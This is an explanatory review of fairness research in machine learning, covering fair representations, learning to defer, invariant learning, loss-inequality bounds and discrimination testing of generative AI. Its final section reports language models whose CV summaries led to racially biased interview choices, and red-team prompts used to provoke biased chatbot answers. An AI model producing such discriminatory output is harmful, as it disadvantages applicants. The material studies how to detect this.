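The code has one number reserved for each sensitive attribute. Training rewards accurate prediction of each attribute from its reserved number, and penalises statistical dependence among the reserved numbers or between them and the rest of the code. Someone who needs decisions to be fair with respect to gender and age can then delete the two corresponding numbers, or replace them with noise, without knowing anyone's gender or age.

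This worked well on artificial images of simple shapes. The researchers had deliberately linked each shape's type to its position, and removing the number for type eliminated almost all the parity gap with little loss of accuracy. Results were mixed on statistics from 1,994 neighbourhoods and on over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, where no method did well for every subgroup. Real sensitive attributes are often correlated with one another, which makes them harder to separate.

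In their discussion section, Creager and colleagues left open how to get the same flexibility for fairness measures other than demographic parity. They also left open how to make representations robust to distribution shift, which occurs when the population a system serves differs from the one whose data trained it.

### Why no representation is fair for every vendor

In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) answered no to both questions. They called the attempt to guarantee fairness across different tasks "basically a futile effort". Ben-David was a member of the Vector Institute, which had itself supported LAFTR and the Flexibly Fair VAE.

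An encoder might put everyone into one of two cells, with half of each group in the first. A bank that accepts everyone in the first cell then accepts 50% of each group, which is perfect parity. If the bank uses the same encoder and rule at another branch, where 80% of one group's applicants and 50% of the other's fall into the first cell, the groups' acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points.

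Lechner and colleagues prove that this can happen with any representation that allows more than one answer. A rule that does not treat everyone identically must accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. In a population of only those people, the parity gap is 100 points.

Their own bank example is less convincing. The training data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a branch has 80 applicants from the first and 37 from the second. They argue that the different ratio undermines parity, but parity compares the share accepted within each group, so the groups' relative sizes do not affect it. Parity depends on which members of each group apply, and this could easily differ between a branch near a university and one in a retirement town.

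The proof also relies on an extreme population. In the two-cell example, if each group's share of the first cell changes by at most 5 points, the gap cannot exceed 10 points. A data owner who can predict roughly how much the population will change can therefore offer a weaker guarantee. Lechner and colleagues accept that parity is attainable when the population is fixed and known to the designer. They doubt this happens often, since loan applicants differ between lenders, branches and dates.

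Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, even in a fixed population, because it depends on the outcome the vendor wants to predict. Lechner and colleagues consider two different outcomes, at least one of which is more common in one group than in the other. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions of both outcomes and also ensure that every classifier satisfies equalized odds for both.

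The earlier loan example, with repayment rates of 80% in group A and 50% in group B, helps show why. Suppose the second outcome is staying in a job for a year, and that in both groups 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters would stay. A lender who used the job prediction to choose borrowers would have the same error rates in both groups. But an employer who used the repayment prediction to choose staff would reject about 8% of the people in A who would have stayed, and 25% of those in B.

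Vendors may also have other data. Lechner and colleagues construct two yes-or-no features, each harmless alone because half of each group has a yes. But the two answers always match in one group and always differ in the other, so anyone who has both features knows everyone's group. A data owner can therefore check a representation thoroughly and still not know what it will reveal when a vendor combines it with data from elsewhere.

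### The price in accuracy

Parity also makes some errors unavoidable when the groups' base rates differ, meaning that the outcome is more common in one group. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. In the loan example, a lender who approves the same share *s* of each group is wrong about at least |0.8 − *s*| of group A and |0.5 − *s*| of group B. These add up to at least 0.3 for any *s*. The earlier compromise of approving 65 people in each group reaches this minimum, with an error rate of 15% in both. If the lender allows a parity gap of 10 points, the minimum total falls to 20%.

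A vendor may not notice these errors in its overall accuracy. If only 5% of applicants came from group B, a lender could approve 80% of each group, make no errors in A and be wrong about 30% of B, for an overall error rate of 1.5%. The errors in B matter less if the recorded outcomes are biased, because some of the decisions counted as errors would then correct for that bias.

As explained earlier, a lender that must satisfy equalized odds as well can do no better than a coin toss. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) extend this result to representations that have the same distribution in each group, both overall and among people with the same outcome. They prove that if base rates differ, such a representation contains no information about the outcome.

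They also calculate how much unfairness a useful decision requires. Usefulness here is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The parity gap plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the usefulness multiplied by the difference in base rates. With base rates of 80% and 50%, a lender who wants a usefulness of 0.8 must accept gaps that add up to at least 0.24.

Matsui Smola and Smola trained three kinds of encoder on three datasets, including the 2013 method and an adversarial one, and most results fell well short of this limit. Existing methods therefore sacrifice more than is mathematically necessary. A rule with separate, randomised thresholds for each group reached the limit over part of the range. But it works only for one known outcome, and whoever applies it must know each person's group, so it does not help a data owner whose vendors are unknown.

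### Attacking the published methods

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) measured how much existing representations reveal about the sensitive attribute, which the impossibility proofs do not show. It tested eight methods on six datasets, with about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated attacks. Each attack used software that searches many model types and settings for the best predictor of the sensitive attribute. This should come closer to the best possible adversary than the few classifiers researchers usually try.

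| Encoder | Methods | Result of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic and unquantized | The 2013 method, an adversarial method like LAFTR, and two others | Recovered the attribute well above chance at many or all fairness settings |
| Stochastic or quantized | The Variational Fair Autoencoder and three others | Fell to about chance at strong fairness settings |

A deterministic encoder always gives the same person the same code, while a stochastic one adds randomness. A quantized encoder rounds its codes to a few possible values. The adversarial method in the test was not LAFTR and was trained differently, so the result is only indirect evidence against LAFTR.

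Among the methods from Zemel's group, the most successful in this test comes from *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015), which he co-wrote. The method uses a random code designed to be independent of the sensitive attribute, but information about the attribute can still leak into the code when the attribute is correlated with the outcome. The paper therefore adds a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many statistics of the code between the two groups. This can detect differences that comparing simple averages would miss. In the earlier example, the two groups have equal average shares, but the average squared share is 0.41 in the first group and 0.25 in the second.

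Cerrato and colleagues explain the leaks with a theorem. If every layer of a network is one-to-one, two different people never get the same code, and no information disappears. An encoder could shrink the difference between men and women to the seventh decimal place, and a good enough attacker could still find it. The attacks are better evidence of leaks than the theorem, which is too broad as stated because not every layer is one-to-one. For example, a layer whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same code.

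The leaking methods often made fair decisions on the task they were trained for, and all eight methods were about equally fair by that measure. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when the attribute and the outcome are correlated, a classifier may look fair only because it predicts badly. A data owner who checks only one classifier's decisions could therefore release a representation that a better classifier could exploit.

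### Representations with certificates

Some newer methods come with a statistical certificate, an upper limit on unfairness that holds with high probability for new people from the same population. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) limits the encoder to a fixed number of cells. This solves the problem of the weak adversary, because the best adversary guesses, for each cell, the group with the larger share of its members there. The data owner can estimate those shares from a sample and allow for sampling error.

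In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the data owner choose the largest acceptable parity gap and the required confidence level. Their method, FRG, trains an encoder and a separate adversary on one part of the data, then uses the rest to calculate an upper limit on the gap that the adversary can produce. If that limit exceeds the acceptable gap, FRG returns "No Solution Found". It does not test another encoder on the same data, because after enough attempts an unfair one would pass by chance.

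Luo and colleagues repeated the training 20 times on each of three datasets, aiming for 90% confidence. FRG stayed within the chosen gap at least 90% of the time and found a solution at least 90% of the time. LAFTR and several other methods could stay within the gap on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE also stayed within the gap, but its certificates were often several times larger than the chosen gap.

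FRG's tighter certificates depend on a stronger assumption, that the adversary is the best possible one. In practice, Luo and colleagues use a trained network instead, so FRG has some of LAFTR's original weakness. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also offers a limited guarantee, since its bounds on unfairness apply only to suitable classes of vendor model.

FRG's certificate remains valid if a vendor predicts a new outcome, because demographic parity does not depend on the true outcome. It may not hold if the vendor's applicants differ from the people in the data owner's sample. Luo and colleagues leave such differences to future work, and Lechner and colleagues' proof rules out a useful certificate that covers all of them.

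## Fairness when people, populations and models change

The certificates for fair representations are based on the assumptions that software makes the final decision and that the people it decides about resemble those in the data owner's sample. Often neither assumption is true. A judge can overrule a risk score, and a hospital may use a model built on another hospital's patients. Zemel, Pitassi and their colleagues worked on both problems in Toronto, and at Columbia they have studied how to check a finished model before anyone relies on it.

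### Handing the right cases to a human

Some decision software can pass a case to a person instead of deciding it. In the older approach, rejection learning, the model receives a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, so it passes on the ones it is least sure about. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores who receives the case. For example, a skin cancer model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment will pass them to a doctor, who may be even worse at recognising them.

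Suppose there are two equally large groups. The model is correct for 90% of group 1 and 70% of group 2, and the human is correct for 95% and 60%.

| Who decides | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Human decides everything | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Human takes group 2, where the model is less sure | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Human takes group 1, where the human is better | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

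Deferring whenever the model is unsure gives a worse result than using either the model or the human alone. To get the last row, the model has to learn from a record of the human's decisions. Madras and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with the human's actual loss on each case. If *s* is 1 when the model defers and 0 when it decides, the loss is

(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × human's loss.

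They prove that this reduces to rejection learning if the human is equally good at every case.

The most accurate arrangement in the table is less equal than the model alone, with a gap of 25 points between the groups instead of 20. The method therefore has an optional penalty for departing from equalized odds, measured on the combined decisions of model and human.

Madras and colleagues ran their experiments with neural networks in place of human decision-makers, using the Heritage Health data and COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by criminal defendants. They tried an accurate decision-maker, a strongly biased one, and an inconsistent one, whose decisions they reversed 30% of the time for younger defendants or, in the health data, for men. With the accurate and biased decision-makers, learning to defer gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than rejection learning. With the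 inconsistent one, the best deferring systems were more accurate than the model or the decision-maker alone, because they deferred less often on the people for whom its decisions were unreliable.

Each simulated decision-maker also had information that the model lacked. On COMPAS, this was whether the defendant later reoffended violently, which no judge could know in advance. The experiments therefore show that the method can exploit strengths and weaknesses that the researchers built into the simulated decision-makers. A real judge's strengths and weaknesses may be harder to learn, and may change once the software starts choosing which cases the judge sees.

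### A flaw in the training loss

Counting mistakes gives little guidance on how to improve a model, so programmers usually minimise a smoother substitute. The best deferral rule is to defer when the human is more likely than the model to be right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that minimising their extension of the *Predict Responsibly* loss to more than two possible answers may not lead to this rule.

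The extended loss measures the model and the human on different scales. It counts the human's mistakes but gives the model a logarithmic penalty, which is high on average when the model's predicted probabilities are close to even. Suppose the model assigns an accurate 60% probability to one answer to a yes-or-no question, while the human is right 55% of the time. The model should decide, but its expected penalty is about 0.67 and the human's is 0.45, so minimising the loss sends the case to the human.

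In an experiment with photographs of ten kinds of object, the network made the opposite error and learned never to defer to the simulated expert, although the expert recognised some kinds of object perfectly. This happened because the network fitted its training examples so closely that its penalty on them approached zero, while the expert's stayed constant.

Mozannar and Sontag's alternative treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the network for the correct answer, and also for "defer" whenever the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the highest-scoring answer is the best choice. In 200 trials on artificial data, their method beat their implementation of the earlier method by an average of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.1.

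The earlier loss does have an advantage when some available combination of model and deferral rule makes no mistakes, because minimising the loss then leads to that combination, at least for linear models and neural networks. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looks for losses that have this guarantee and are also Bayes-consistent, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the approach.

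Another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments used 24,783 tweets to measure how much more often a system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 22.6 points for a classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. A system that gave each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more confident had a gap of 44.9 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better.

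A classifier and an expert together can be less fair than either alone if the deferral rule helps one group more. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 30% of one group's harmless tweets and 10% of the other's, and the expert wrongly flags 5% of each. If only the second group's tweets go to the expert, the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 25. The fairness penalty in *Predict Responsibly* applies to the combined decisions and is designed to reduce such gaps, so it would be worth keeping even with a better loss.

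### Groups and environments

Learning to defer accounts for who makes the decision but doesn't address changes in the population. Lechner and colleagues proved that no representation can guarantee parity for every possible population. However, some patterns in data are more stable than others, and a model that relies on the stable ones should be less affected when the population changes.

Invariant learning looks for these patterns by comparing environments, such as the records of different hospitals. The best-known method is Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM tries to learn a representation that relates to the outcome in the same way in every environment. If 30% of patients with a given representation have a disease in one hospital, 30% of patients with that representation should have it in the others. Training penalizes the model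 if rescaling its scores would reduce its error in any one environment.

In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) pointed out that fairness researchers had been imposing the same conditions on groups of people.

| What must be equal | Robustness method, for environments | Fairness counterpart, for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Risk Extrapolation | CVaR fairness |
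| Outcome rate among people with the same representation or score | IRM | Group sufficiency |
| Average prediction among people with the same true outcome | Conditional adversarial training | Equalized odds |

This lets researchers in one field borrow the other's algorithms, but the two problems aren't identical. Creager and colleagues warn that a new algorithm may be unable to undo unfairness that comes from predicting the wrong thing or from how the data was collected. If every hospital under-diagnoses women to the same degree, the under-diagnosis is a stable pattern, which IRM isn't designed to remove.

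### What stayed constant in toxic comments

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) tested whether invariant risk minimization (IRM) could make a comment filter fairer. They used comments from news sites, where annotators had marked about 28% of comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. A filter trained on such data may learn to treat any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity.

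The researchers exaggerated this problem by choosing which comments to include. In one training environment, 80% of comments either mentioned the group and were toxic or didn't mention it and were harmless. In the other, 90% fit this pattern, but in the test set only 10% did. The equalized odds gap below is the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, in percentage points.

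| Group mentioned | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, IRM | Equalized odds gap, ordinary training | Equalized odds gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

IRM was fairer by this measure for every group, but it was not a good filter. Half the test comments were toxic, so guessing would have scored 50%. Adragna and colleagues estimated that a model could reach 80% without using the misleading pattern. They also used test data to choose the training settings, which favours both methods.

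They then looked for the stable pattern that IRM had found, which was probably comment length. IRM scored 62% when they represented a comment by the sum of its word codes, which grows with length, but only 50% when they used the average, which doesn't. Length is an odd reason to delete a comment, and it would be a much less useful predictor on a site with a strict length limit. IRM can remove only patterns that vary between the training environments, and length had predicted toxicity in both.

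### Finding environments without labels

IRM requires each record to be labelled with the environment it comes from. In fairness problems this often requires data on people's race or religion, which an organisation may be unable to collect. Creager and colleagues designed their two-step method, EIIL, for these cases.

1. Train an ordinary model, called the reference model, and freeze it. Then search for the division of the training data into two environments that makes this model's scores most inconsistent, so that the same score goes with different outcomes in each.
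2. Train a new model that has to work consistently across the two environments.

A standard test with coloured digits shows how this works. A model must distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and in training its colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. An ordinary model therefore learns to rely on colour. It fails on the test set, where colour predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time.

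If the reference model relies on colour, the most inconsistent division puts the images whose colour matches their label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then always predicts the right label in the first environment and the wrong one in the second, so the new model can't use it consistently and has to use shape.

| Test | Ordinary training | EIIL | Method given environments or groups |
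|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, accuracy on worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Altered Adult data, accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | Not reported |
| Toxic comments, accuracy on worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On the digits, EIIL did better than IRM did with the environments supplied in the dataset. In those environments, colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time, a much weaker contrast than between always and never matching. The Waterbirds images show birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the hardest group is waterbirds on land, with only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

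The Adult result comes closest to a conventional fairness problem, but the change in population is extreme. Creager and colleagues resampled the data so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in training, then reversed the figures in the test data. A rival method that also works without group labels scored 61.3%.

The toxic comments result is weaker evidence than it looks. The reference model that worked best there gave every comment the same prediction, so EIIL only separated the toxic comments from the harmless ones and did not discover any hidden groups. The researchers also chose the settings by checking accuracy on the worst group in validation data, which requires the group labels that the method is meant to work without.

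### Can unlabelled data reveal what is stable?

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no method can identify the stable pattern from pooled data alone. In their example, two clues predict a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the clues are income and postcode, and the outcome is whether a borrower repays. In the pooled data, income is right 75% of the time and postcode 85%. Income may be equally accurate everywhere, while postcode is right 80% of the time in one city and 90% in another. Or postcode may be equally accurate everywhere, while income is right 80% of the time in one city and 70% in the other. Both situations produce the same pooled data, so a lender with only that data can't know which clue is stable.

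EIIL avoids this problem by assuming that the reference model has learned the unreliable clue. When Lin and colleagues changed the digits test so that colour was the stable clue and shape the misleading one, EIIL scored 17.8%, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training and 84.7% for IRM with the true environments.

Creager and colleagues had already reported a similar failure. When they made fewer than 10% of the labels wrong, the ordinary model used as a reference learned shape, and EIIL then trained the next model to ignore shape. They left open how to choose a reference model in general, but suggested using validation data that reflect the expected kind of change. This is reasonable for users who know roughly what will change, but it means that the training data alone are not enough.

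Later methods add information or assumptions. Lin and colleagues infer the environments from facts such as the time or place of each record, and give conditions under which this identifies the stable clues. A bank, for example, would normally have the date and branch of every application. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) does not need these facts, but assumes a particular structure for how the data arise. Neither method contradicts the theorem, which applies only when there is no extra information or assumption.

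### Guarantees about unequal losses

At Columbia, Zemel and Pitassi turned to the more modest task of measuring how unevenly an existing model's errors fall on people and putting a limit on that unevenness. In *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023) borrow measures that economists use for income inequality. One is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone bears the same loss and approaches 1 if a few people bear all of it. If one of ten people loses 100 and the others lose nothing, the average loss is the same as if each had lost 10, but the coefficient is 0.9 instead of 0.

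The method uses the model's losses on a validation sample to bound the curve that shows what share of people have a loss below each value. The resulting band contains the true curve with a chosen probability. The Gini coefficient is a ratio, so its upper limit is the largest numerator the band allows divided by the smallest denominator. The same band gives limits on other measures, including the difference between two groups' median losses. A developer can then choose the model with the lowest limit.

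Deng and colleagues applied this to a toxicity filter, using comments that mentioned Black women, white women, Black men and white men. With only 100 comments per group, an older technique gave an upper bound of 0.91 on the largest difference in median loss between groups, which is nearly useless because the loss runs from 0 to 1. Their technique lowered the bound to 0.016, and the observed difference was close to zero.

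The Gini coefficient needs no data on race or gender, so it is attractive when an organisation can't collect that data. For the same reason, it can't show who bears the losses. A model whose errors all fall on one minority can have the same coefficient as one whose errors fall on random people. Comparing the median loss of each group does take groups into account, but it can miss very high losses among a minority of a group's members.

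"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds for any distribution of losses. It still requires future cases to come from the same population as the validation sample. The training data can come from a different population, as they did in one experiment on images of cells. A hospital could therefore test a model trained elsewhere on a sample of its own patients and get a valid limit, but it would need a new sample if its patient population changed.

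### Passing the test and still discriminating

All these measures need a loss for each person, which is hard to define when a model writes text. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) shows how a convenient substitute can mislead. Zemel and the Columbia law professor Talia Gillis are among its authors.

In their main example, an employer uses a language model to summarise applications for a social work job, and a manager reads the summaries and decides whom to interview. The researchers generated 250 CVs without names, then made four copies of each, giving the copies typically white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. Five small language models summarised the CVs. A standard score, ROUGE, measured how closely each summary's wording matched a reference summary from a larger model.

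All five models were fair by this test, since their average scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups. Llama-2-7B had the highest score, so an employer might well have chosen it. But when another language model played the manager and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected white candidates at a rate 5% higher than that of Black or Hispanic candidates with identical CVs. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest difference was under 2%.

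To find the source of the bias, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise the CVs without names and added the names only for the manager. The bias fell significantly, so most of it probably came from the summaries. ROUGE can miss this kind of bias. In one pair from a third model, the summary for "John Harris" was longer and more positive than the one for "Diego Hernandez", and only Harris got an interview, although the Hernandez summary had the better ROUGE score. Comparing length, tone and mentions of relevant qualities across groups would have shown that Gemma was the fairer choice.

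The simulated manager is a weakness, though Zollo and colleagues do not claim that it behaves like a real one. The models are also old and small by current standards, so their ranking matters little now. The measurement problem would remain even with a realistic manager and newer, larger models. Equal ROUGE scores show that summaries are equally close to a reference, but they do not show who gets the interview, which is what matters under US employment law.

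Tests designed to provoke offensive answers can be just as unreliable. Zollo and colleagues used seven language models to write hostile questions about women and put them to four chatbots. Llama3-8B was the most easily provoked overall, but it looked like the least biased of the four when tested only with Mistral-7B's questions. A developer who ran only that test could unknowingly release the worst chatbot, and one who ran all seven could publish only the most favourable result. The researchers recommend using several kinds of attack and publishing the prompts and code. Even then, the results apply only to the model as tested, and users can change its fairness afterwards by adjusting settings such as how randomly it chooses words.
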